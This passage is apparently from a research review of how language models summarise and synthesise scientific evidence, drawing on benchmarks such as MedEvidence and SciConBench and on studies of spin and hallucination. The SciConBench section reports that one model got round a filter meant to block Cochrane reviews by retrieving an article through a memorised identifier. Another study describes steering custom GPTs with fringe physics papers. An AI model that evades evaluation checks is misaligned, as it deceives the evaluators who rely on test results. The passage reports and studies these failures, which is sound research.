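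The team then removed trials to change the pooled result from a significant effect to no significant effect, or the reverse. GPT-4's summaries agreed with the pooled result in 64% of the original reviews but only 53% of the altered ones. The program that measured agreement was crude, and even the experts' own summaries agreed with the pooled results only 69% of the time by its measure. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the published conclusions during training, which would have inflated the original scores.

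Later systems still leave out one side of a dispute. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked research agents debate questions worded to favour one answer. They counted a reply as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for that answer and one against. This test is easy to pass, yet GPT-5's research agent gave one-sided replies to 54.7% of the questions, You.com's to 63.1% and Microsoft's Copilot to 94.8%. The agents were less often overconfident than ordinary AI search. These are 2025 products and the questions were not about sets of papers, so the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it now occurs in science.

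### The Spanish-plume test

A false consensus is hard to catch without knowing the whole literature. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) chose a topic with a literature small enough to know in full, the Spanish plume, which is a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. In 2025, Schultz and two other researchers published a review of 102 articles that use the term. Eighteen discuss the plume in substance, and 84 mention it only in passing.

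When five AI tools searched for these articles, the best found 42 and all five together found 57. Much of the shortfall was due to a lack of access. With a university library login, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 82 articles, up from 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

The team then gave all 102 articles to Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents that a user uploads. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles but also counted many passing mentions as substantial.

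| Tool | Passing mentions misclassified, of 84 | Articles classed as substantial |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 (79%) | 84 |
| NotebookLM | 65 (77%) | 83 |
| Claude Code | 34 (40%) | 52 |

Codex's version presents the literature as having 84 relevant articles, when it has 18. Such a mistake can make agreement look much wider than it is, because an article that repeats a description in its introduction seems to confirm that description.

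Each tool then wrote a synthesis on ten themes. The prompt required the tools to cite a page for every claim and to give real studies more weight than passing mentions. It also prohibited them from presenting repeated but unsupported claims as facts, or calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus" and described the plume as the main cause of Europe's worst summer storms.

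That wording appeared under a theme where the tools had to identify areas of agreement, and all three were unusually confident there. The theme may have encouraged this because it implied that the literature contained agreement, just as asking which of two methods is more promising implies that one of them is.

NotebookLM's synthesis contained only two direct quotations, and both had errors. It attributed one to a 2024 article on windstorms in France, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. The synthesis therefore presented one reader's opinion of a draft as a published finding. The other quotation had the wrong page number. The quotations that the team checked in Claude Code's synthesis were accurate, and Codex's synthesis had none.

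Some errors came from the literature itself. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do. In the original 1968 definition, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The synthesis repeated a confusion that the 2025 review aimed to correct.

### Accurate but not insightful

Two experts rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one. Schultz had led the 2025 review, and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, who studies severe storms, had no part in it. They scored each theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including veracity and insight.

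| Tool | Veracity, Schultz | Insight, Schultz | Veracity, Anderson-Frey | Insight, Anderson-Frey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Both experts rated every tool higher for veracity than for insight, but the gap varied by expert. Anderson-Frey found little insight in any of the syntheses, while Schultz gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight, almost as high as its veracity score. Across all criteria, the two gave the same score only 24% of the time, and they ranked the tools differently. One topic and one run per tool are too few to show which tool is best.

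Al Kalbani and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to their own prompt. Its rules about evidence all penalised unsupported statements, and none rewarded justified interpretation. The prompt asked the tools to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles, but it did not define these labels, and only the last allowed the tools to connect articles. The safest way to follow the prompt was therefore to report the contents of each article without interpreting or connecting them.

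This matters for the SmoothScore experiment, whose calibration instructions also consist mainly of things to avoid. The instructions reduced smoothing, but nobody rated the reports for insight. Neither study tested a prompt that asks for both calibration and insight, for example by requesting the best-supported explanation of a disagreement and the evidence against it.

### Which papers count, and how often

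A model also has to recognise when several papers report the same evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends separating results that other teams have reproduced from those that only one laboratory supports, and warns against treating papers that use the same data as independent. If the team behind the made-up trial published three articles about its 180 participants, a synthesis that cited them as "three studies" would count the same participants three times.

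The choice of papers can change a review's conclusion before any evidence is weighed. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, started with 280 papers on how food systems change. They had a language model write one review from papers it had selected and another from papers the researchers had selected. The two selections overlapped by only 20%. The review of the model's selection was mainstream and politically neutral, while the other was critical and discussed who holds power, although nobody had asked for either view. A reader who saw only one of the reviews could easily mistake its outlook for that of the whole field. The researchers compared the reviews by reading them and covered only one topic, so the study illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

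One way to avoid a false consensus is to postpone the overall conclusion. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than the standard theory can explain. Physicists have argued for decades about why they do. A model read about 18,000 highly cited papers one at a time and scored each paper's support for each of nine rival explanations from 0 to 5. About 5,400 papers supported at least one explanation.

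Keeping the scores separate preserved the disagreement. The favoured explanation varied with the type of material and changed as physicists discovered new materials. Copper-based materials dominate the papers, so a single verdict on the whole literature would have leaned towards the explanation that suits them. Many of the patterns matched what specialists already knew. Rewording the prompts changed the scores little in a test on 50 papers, though switching to another model changed them more.

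Physicists have not settled the question, so the method's results can't be checked against a known answer. The method also measures how much support an explanation has in highly cited papers, and that support can reflect fashion as well as evidence. Cheng and colleagues stress that an explanation with few papers behind it is not necessarily wrong.

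## Weak or slanted evidence taken at face value

A synthesis can report its sources accurately and still mislead, because the sources may overstate their findings or rest on poor studies. One synthesis of weather papers repeated a confusion about the Spanish plume that was already in the literature. Suppose the abstract of the made-up blood-pressure trial gives only the result for the 140 completers and concludes that the drug is an effective treatment for older adults. If a model repeated this conclusion, checking its synthesis against the abstract would reveal no error.

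A paper can also describe a weak study honestly. Suppose another team gives the drug to 12 people and a placebo to 12 others, and reports a difference of 9 mmHg. The nurses who take the readings know who is on the drug, so they may round those patients' borderline readings down if they expect it to work. In groups this small, a few unusual patients can also create a large difference. The summary "a trial found a 9 mmHg drop" is faithful to the paper but gives the reader no reason to doubt the number.

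### How experts grade evidence

Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a study's design, conduct or reporting skewed its result. For a randomised trial, reviewers check whether the researchers really assigned treatments at random, whether participants kept to their assigned treatment, and how many results are missing. They also check whether the people measuring the outcome knew which treatment each participant had received, and whether the researchers chose which results to report after seeing them. A trial with a high risk of bias may still have reached the right answer, but it is weaker evidence for that answer.

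Many reviewers then use a scale called GRADE to rate their certainty in all the evidence on one outcome.

| GRADE rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could differ substantially |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially |

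Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials have a high risk of bias, inconsistent results or imprecise estimates, or if they covered different patients or outcomes from those in question. They also lower it if researchers seem to have left unfavourable results unpublished. Evidence from observational studies, in which the researchers do not assign the treatment, normally starts with a low rating.

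### MedEvidence

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reach the same conclusions as experts when given the same studies. A systematic review uses a fixed method to gather and weigh all the evidence on one question. The team's benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same when one treatment is compared with another.

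The model received the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion (329 articles across the benchmark), with full text for the 114 that were openly available and abstracts for the rest. It chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect, or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" meant that the reviewers had analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" meant that they had too little to analyse. For questions based on a pooled analysis, studies with usable numbers had to carry at least 75% of its weight, so missing text should explain few of the errors.

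DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate of the 24 models, at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Without the articles, DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4%, so it was not simply remembering the published reviews.

The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower". They did slightly worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. They often confused "uncertain effect", which means the effect is unknown, with "no difference", which is a finding about the treatments.

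Accuracy also rose with the reviewers' certainty in the evidence. Models that take reported results at face value would show this pattern, because they would be right when the evidence is strong and wrong when the reviewers distrust it. However, the two patterns overlap, since questions with uncertain answers mostly rest on low-certainty evidence.

Accuracy also depended heavily on whether the studies supported the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 got 92% of questions right when every study did and 41% when none did. But the team decided which answer each study supported by asking DeepSeek V3 itself, one study at a time. For a question with only one study, this label is almost the same as whether the model gets the question right. Clinicians who relabelled a sample agreed with the model 74% of the time, so the 51-point gap probably overstates the effect.

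Longer inputs lowered accuracy, though not for every model. In the version published at the ICLR conference, Polzak and colleagues (2026) found no consistent decline among models with more than 100 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3 scored 64% when given only abstracts and 46% when given only full texts, but the questions were different. When the team replaced full texts with abstracts on the same questions, most of the best models did worse. The weakest models often improved, probably because they could not handle the longer text.

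### What the models overlooked

Some wrong answers came from counting how many trials found a significant difference instead of pooling their results. Three trials of resuscitation by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths. No trial found a significant difference in survival to hospital discharge, so a model answered "no difference". The reviewers pooled the trials, each of which was too small to show a difference alone, and found that survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%).

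In other cases, models accepted a study's own comparison without checking whether it was the right one. A trial of methylphenidate in people with Parkinson's disease compared each group's fatigue with its level at the start. Fatigue fell significantly in the drug group and by a smaller, non-significant amount in the placebo group. The reviewers compared the two groups' improvements directly and found no difference. All 24 models failed this question, and DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue.

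All 24 models also failed a question about schools that tested the contacts of COVID-19 cases daily instead of sending them home for ten days. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper but mentioned neither problem and answered "no difference". It also relied on a figure for infections with symptoms, although the question covered all infections.

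Models can also be too doubtful. Three trials tested a device that closes a hole in the heart to prevent strokes. None found a significant benefit among everyone assigned to the device, but one found a benefit among people who followed the treatment plan. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because of that result. The reviewers answered "no difference" because they normally rely on results for everyone assigned to each group.

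### Prompts, clinicians and newer models

Telling models to weigh the evidence did not solve the problem. In an expert-guided prompt, Polzak and colleagues told models to summarise each study's design and participants, grade its evidence, and then answer from the summaries. This helped the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. But the models had to work from their own summaries, which can lose details, so the test does not show that advice about study quality is useless.

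The human baseline in the ICLR version makes the models' scores look less bad. Three outside clinicians each answered 20 questions from the same texts, taking about ten minutes per question, and got 72% right on average. Sixty answers are too few to show that clinicians do better than the best model. The clinicians also agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.43), which suggests that distinguishing "no difference" from "uncertain effect" is partly a matter of judgement. The original reviewers had far more time, since a systematic review takes 67 weeks on average.

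Some of the models' errors were only in format. The scoring program required an exact match, so DeepSeek V3 lost a mark for putting the correct answer, "lower", in bold. Llama 4 Maverick often failed to give a valid answer, and its score rose from 45% to 63% when the prompt included three worked examples.

Both versions of the study cover only models from 2025 or earlier, and tests of GPT-5 have had mixed results. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found it only 2% to 6% ahead of the much smaller GPT-4o-mini on questions from systematic reviews. Accuracy was higher for often-cited reviews, so that test may partly measure memory. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found GPT-5 models indistinguishable from experts when they filled in structured assessments of papers on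 microbes and cancer, though the models were still weak at criticising methods and spotting contradictions.

Structured assessment may help because models do not always use the information they encode about a claim. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 open-weight models on 20,611 medical claims with known grades of evidence. A simple statistical program could estimate a claim's grade from the numbers a model computes as it reads, with a median score of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But when asked to state the grades, the models did no better than chance. The claims' wording also partly reveals the grade, so the program's result does not necessarily mean that a model has judged the evidence.

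### Spin in abstracts

Spin is wording that makes a study's results look better than the data support. One earlier survey found it in about 60% of abstracts of randomised trials with no significant result for their main outcome. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether spin sways language models.

The study used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had no significant main result but were reported with spin, and 30 versions that other researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. In one trial, 400 women with advanced breast cancer received one of two treatments, and the time until the cancer progressed did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.43). The original abstract called the new treatment "at least as effective" as the other and added that the results slightly favoured it. The rewritten abstract said that the new treatment was "not more effective".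 Failing to find a significant difference does not show that two treatments are equally good, so the original wording claimed too much.

Clinicians and cancer researchers had rated these abstracts in an earlier study, and 22 models answered the same questions on a scale from 0 to 10. When asked whether the treatment would benefit patients, the experts rated the versions with spin 0.71 points higher than those without, and the models rated them 3.38 points higher on average. Every model was more affected than the experts. The rewritten abstracts sometimes included extra results, such as the number of deaths, so part of the shift may have been a reasonable response to new information. But the experts read the same two sets of abstracts, and their ratings differed much less.

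Many of the models could detect spin when asked. Their average accuracy was 67%, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But the six models that scored above 80% were still generally more swayed by spin than the experts were.

The models also kept the spin when they wrote summaries for the public. All 22 models rewrote the abstracts for a ten-year-old, and three model judges rated the treatments from those summaries alone. Depending on the judge, treatments scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher for benefit when the original abstract had spin than when it did not. The gaps were about as large for the original abstracts, so there is no clear evidence that the models added more spin. No members of the public took part, so the effect on real readers is unknown.

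Yun and colleagues then tried several prompts to reduce the effect.

| What the prompt included | Extra points for benefit with spin |
|---|---|
| The abstract only | 3.38 |
| The model's own earlier verdict on whether it had spin | 2.59 |
| The correct verdict | 1.94 |
| A request to look for spin and then rate the treatment | 1.14 |
| Experts, for comparison | 0.71 |

The last prompt, which also told the models to be more sceptical of abstracts with spin, removed about two-thirds of the effect. The test could not show whether this made them too sceptical, because none of the trials had a significant main result, so a model that rated every treatment at zero would have looked perfectly resistant to spin.

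A later test used 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, along with versions rewritten by GPT-4o. The effect was smaller, at 1.99 points, and all but one of the models showed it. Giving the models the correct verdict on whether an abstract contained spin reduced the effect to 1.05 points. Their own verdicts, which were only 60% accurate on these abstracts, did not reduce it.

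### Measuring overstatement within a paper

These abstracts were labelled only as having spin or not, but claims can be overstated to different degrees. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores a paper's claims from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). It compares each claim with evidence from the same paper, so the score does not depend on whether the claim is true.

To build their dataset, they took 872 machine-learning papers with public peer reviews and had eight models do the labelling:

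1. The models picked out the authors' own claims from the abstract and introduction, 10,641 in all.
2. For each claim, they selected the sentences, tables and figures in the rest of the paper that bore on it.
3. Each model scored the claim against this evidence, first without the peer reviews and then again with each review in turn.

Reading a review raised scores by an average of only 0.028 across the claims the team used in testing, but it made the models agree more with one another.

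James and colleagues showed how much the wording of a claim matters by writing several versions of one claim and scoring each against the same evidence. The claim came from a paper which found that embeddings, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent sentences, tend to move towards zero during training.

| Version of the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| The paper formally proves that embeddings converge at zero | 0.85 |
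| They move inward consistently, which clarifies neglected regions | 0.60 |
| They move towards zero, and more areas become well defined | 0.20 |
| The movement seems to be one of several processes at work | 0.10 |

The first version scored highest because the paper contained experiments and no proof. The third version was marked down slightly because it omitted the conditions under which the movement occurs.

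A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, learned to predict other models' averaged scores fairly well. Training raised its agreement with those scores from 0.32 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the best untrained models reached 0.49. However, the only comparison with people involved two evaluators and 30 claims, and gave a moderate-to-good agreement of 0.62.

RIGOURATE would be most useful for checking an abstract before a model repeats it. It is less useful for finding weak studies, because a modest claim can match a badly biased result. The claim "blood pressure was 9 mmHg lower in our 12 treated patients" fits the small trial's data even if the nurses knew which patients were treated. The program was also trained on only one field, and abstracts in medicine or history follow different conventions.

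### Sources that contradict the scientific consensus

Whole groups of papers can be unreliable, and a paper's own evidence may not reveal this. For *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two custom versions of ChatGPT, both running GPT-5.1. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, a website for work outside mainstream science. One set was about gravitational waves and the other was about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. Physicists can measure it but have no accepted explanation for its value.

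When asked whether a deeper law explains the constant, ordinary ChatGPT answered that no explanation exists yet, though a future theory might provide one. The custom version answered yes and listed ten explanations, based on ideas such as packed spheres, knots and the golden ratio. On gravitational waves, it answered that the LIGO detectors had recorded real signals, but not ripples in spacetime. Two physicists marked the answers out of 10. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on every question, and the custom version never scored above 2 on gravitational waves.

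The instructions in this experiment told the custom versions to treat the viXra papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that led back to viXra, so the results do not show that a model will believe any paper it reads. Collins and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of how easily someone could mislead the public this way. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and nobody had to retrain the model.

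Those instructions don't explain one fault in the answers. The custom version described formulas for the constant as "several independent but mutually consistent" forms, although the papers' derivations were unrelated and gave different values. One paper predicted about 1/136.85, and another gave two values near 1/137.036. The model could have compared the ten papers, but it merged them into a single view, which it attributed to "the literature".

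### Should a summary correct its source?

Most of these failures look less like failures if a summariser's job is to report the source rather than correct it. Someone who asks for a summary of a paper wants to know what the paper says. If the model replaces the paper's conclusion with its own without saying so, the reader can't tell whose view it is. The model may also be wrong. In the biology puzzles by Zeevi and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's expectations led it away from the answer that best fitted the evidence. A model that corrected every surprising paper would suppress new discoveries along with mistakes.

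Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested an extreme case of this faithfulness to the source. They replaced the treatment in 203 MedEvidence questions, and in the studies supplied with them, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The nine models mostly answered as if the replacement were a real treatment. One model's reasoning included the idea that a SIM card might be a flat, absorbable material. Even with instructions to be sceptical, the models chose "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for the replacements than for the real treatments.

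The models chose "uncertain" more often when they saw the question without the studies, so they had some relevant knowledge. Mo and colleagues do not claim that a model should always resist such evidence. An answer that follows the supplied trials is defensible if the user only wants to know what those trials found, but a patient who asks whether a treatment works needs a warning if the studies recommend heroin.

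A summary can do both jobs if it attributes the conclusion and then describes the support for it. How much the model must add depends on the problem. To correct spin, it usually needs only the paper, since the disappointing result is reported there, often in the abstract, and a faithful summary includes it. With a weak study, the facts are in the methods section, but the model has to know why it matters that the nurses knew who was on the drug. To assess fringe physics, the model needs to know other research, so the summary should make clear that the objection comes from outside the paper and cite its source.

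For the made-up trial with the slanted abstract, a model with the full paper could write: "The authors call the drug effective, but blood pressure was lower only among the 140 people who completed treatment. Among all 180 participants, the trial found no difference."

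## Invented findings and reversed results

In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper, and the summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27% (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*). Illingworth had written the paper with Kirsten Jack and knew that it contained no such finding. The study was qualitative and did not look at memory. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops in Manchester and Bristol with asylum seekers, refugees and people living with mental health needs, and read the participants' poems to learn what these groups knew and thought about environmental change. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication.

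This is one anecdote, so it can't be used to estimate how often such inventions occur. Illingworth does not say whether Claude had the full text or was working from the title and its training. In Illingworth's own use, models have since almost stopped inventing references, and the usual problem is now a summary that claims more than its source. An invented finding is hard to notice because a precise figure makes a sentence look as if somebody has checked it. Only a reader who knew the study would have doubted the figure in this case.

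### How training fills gaps

When the text in the context window does not determine the next detail, the model fills it in from its training. Many papers give a percentage after words like "improved memory by", so the model is likely to write one even when it has no information about the correct figure. Training can also lead a model to reverse a result. If most texts about a treatment describe it as helpful, a model may report a benefit from a trial that found none. Expectations misled Claude Opus 5 in a similar way in the biology puzzles by Zeevi and colleagues.

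*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of why models invent facts. The account starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but pretraining does not produce such a model because it would be useless at predicting text.

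Their proof compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can act as a judge: it accepts a statement if it assigns that statement a probability above a certain threshold. If half of the test statements are true and the other half are random errors, then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

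A model's error rate is at least twice the error rate of a judge that labels a statement true when the model gives it a probability above a threshold, minus the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, minus the model's miscalibration. Miscalibration is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. For the birthday of someone who appears nowhere in the training text, the ratio is small too, because there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. The judge can only guess whether a given date is right, so it is wrong about half the time. Doubling that gives an error rate close to one, which means that a model that names a date will nearly always name a wrong one.

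Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such gaps are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's result that the share of items seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because the training text repeats them many times, but the exact result of a small study, like an obscure person's birthday, may appear only once.

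This result covers answers from memory, before any later training. A model with the whole paper in its context window does not need to recall the paper's findings, so the theory fits synthesis best when the number is missing from the model's input. Models can also fabricate details when the documents are in their input, and Roig found that most did so more often as the input grew.

### Rewards for guessing

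Later training is supposed to remove these inventions. Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so even a wild guess is better than declining to answer.

If a model gains one point for a right answer and loses L points for a wrong one, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

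In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a simple safeguard. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions. With the safeguard, a model wrote two answers, compared them, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. The table gives the average score per question, first as plain accuracy and then with a one-point penalty for each error. The models were told about the penalty in the question.

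| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also discarded some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When wrong answers were penalised, the safeguard improved every score. At stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without it, which is worse than declining every question.

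People who rate answers during training may add to the pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models learn this preference. In a summary, raters might prefer "improved memory by 27%" to "the study did not measure memory", though neither work tested this.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) supports the incentive-based explanation. Rewarding models moderately during training for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, and that their analysis of training does not separate the two empirically.

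In a reply that matters more for synthesis, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* argues that a model that declines to answer avoids a false statement but still fails at the task. It adds that a model with the right documents can misread them or fail to reconcile them with what it learned in training. Rewarding a model for expressing doubt helps only if it has some sign that it might be wrong. OpenHands reported hospital deaths as deaths within 90 days in the SELECT2 trial, and a rule about admitting ignorance might not have prevented that error.

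Writers also disagree about whether invention is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says models can avoid it by declining to answer. Much of the disagreement comes from how hallucination is defined. The proof counts any departure from the correct answer, which would include "I don't know", while OpenAI counts only false statements.

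### Questions from Cochrane reviews

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) introduced SciConBench, a test of how often a model misstates a body of research, which short factual questions cannot show. It has 9,214 questions, each from a Cochrane systematic review. A language model turned each review's stated objective into a question, and the reviewers' conclusion serves as the reference answer. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and found 92% faithful to the review.

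The main experiment used 268 reviews published after January 2025, when the training data of the newest model in the test ended. The systems had to search the web for evidence and write a conclusion one paragraph long. A research agent could simply look up the Cochrane review, so the team ran the test both with open access to the web and with a filter that blocked:

- pages on Cochrane's own sites
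- search results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own title
- search results published after the review
- any opened page that contained "Cochrane" or the review's title

The filter intervened in 50% to 82% of Google searches by the five systems that used them enough for a useful count. In a check of 150 search results and pages, it had removed every Cochrane review, though some indirect traces remained, such as news coverage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the team tested later, bypassed the filter by using a review's identifier, memorised in training, to fetch the article from another database. The team then closed that route.

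### How the scoring works

A program splits each answer into atomic facts, and a model judge compares each fact with the abstract and plain-language summary of the Cochrane review. The judge labels the fact as supported, contradicted or neither. If s is the share of supported facts and c the share of contradicted ones, then

precision = s × (1 − c)

Suppose an answer contains 20 facts, of which 10 are supported, 2 are contradicted and 8 are neither. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Recall is the share of facts in the reviewers' conclusion that also appear in the answer, and F1 combines precision and recall as before.

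The penalty for contradictions is mild. If 10 of the 20 facts are supported and none is contradicted, precision is 0.50. If the answer reverses its main finding, changing one fact from supported to contradicted, precision falls only to 0.43, even though a doctor who acted on that finding might consider the whole answer worthless.

### The scores

The table gives the average F1 for the eight main systems. The team also tested three of them without search.

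| System | From memory | Open web | Review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Deep Research (100 questions) | – | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

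Every system did worse when it could not reach the review. OpenAI's o3-deep-research then scored highest, at 0.337, down from 0.508 when it could reach it. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent skill in the open test came from finding an existing synthesis.

Searching for the original studies hardly helped, at least by this measure. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 from memory and 0.300 after searching with the review blocked. Its recall rose slightly, from 0.382 to 0.408, but its precision fell from 0.366 to 0.294. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. Searching helped both models cover more of the reviewers' conclusions, but it also led them to add more statements that the reviews did not support.

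Newer models have improved, but most only slightly. In September 2026 the team tested seven of them on 185 reviews, again with the answers blocked. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall (0.481) and the lowest precision (0.264). This test used a different sample of reviews, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress.

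### What a low score means

A fact that the review does not support may still be true, so the precision of 0.44 does not mean that more than half of the facts were wrong. With the review blocked, the judge rated 45% of o3-deep-research's facts as supported and 6% as contradicted. Some of the other 49% may have been invented, but others could have been correct details from trials, background knowledge, or results that appear in the full review but not in its summary.

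The length of the answers also matters. The reviewers' conclusions, which served as the reference, contained about 11 facts on average, and GPT-5.1's answers contained about 53, so the answers were bound to include material that the reference lacked.

Length also affects the share of conclusions that contradicted the review at least once. This share ranged from 44.8% to 84.0% across all the study's runs, with and without blocking. DR Tulu, which had the worst F1, had the lowest rate, and GPT-5.1 with open access had the highest. Yet the judge marked 5.3% of DR Tulu's individual facts as contradictions and only 4.3% of GPT-5.1's. DR Tulu wrote about 16 facts per answer, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake. Across the eight systems, between 3.6% and 8.4% of facts contradicted the review.

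Each answer contains so many facts that even an accurate judge could wrongly find contradictions in a large share of answers. If the judge wrongly marked 2% of sound facts as contradictions, independently of one another, about two-thirds of answers with 53 facts would have at least one false mark. How often the judge makes this mistake is uncertain, because the facts that doctors labelled to test it included only 19 contradictions.

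Doctors often disagreed with each other as well. Two of them gave the same label to 69% of the facts in answers (kappa 0.52), and agreed on 83% of decisions about whether an answer covered a fact from the reviewers' conclusion (kappa 0.66). The model judge agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable substitute for one doctor, but it does not settle the cases that doctors dispute.

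To find out how high a score could go, Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions for 100 of the reviews as if a model had written them. These scored 0.95, so the program that splits and compares facts deducts little when the content is right. But this was nearly a comparison of a text with itself. Another team of experts might choose different details, or judge borderline trials differently, and score well below 0.95 without being wrong. Nobody has measured that score, so the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's score and an independent expert's is unknown.

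Blocking the Cochrane review also makes the task harder than ordinary use, where a good answer would start from it. Cochrane's reviewers have far more time and can often read papers behind paywalls. Even so, the low recall is a weakness. True but irrelevant details can lower precision, but they cannot explain why most systems left out well over half of the reviewers' conclusions.

### Reversed effects, misstated certainty and made-up numbers

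Jung and colleagues also read 30 of the conclusions for errors. One common error was to change the direction of an effect. A Cochrane review found that surgery to remove the clot after a brain haemorrhage may improve the chance of a good outcome and reduce deaths, but o3-deep-research wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery.

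The example is ambiguous because the model's sentence was about early open surgery, including two named trials, while the review's conclusion covered surgery aimed at clot removal more generally. The sentence could be accurate about those trials and still give the wrong answer to the question. Models in the MedEvidence test made a similar mistake when they counted significant trials instead of pooling the results.

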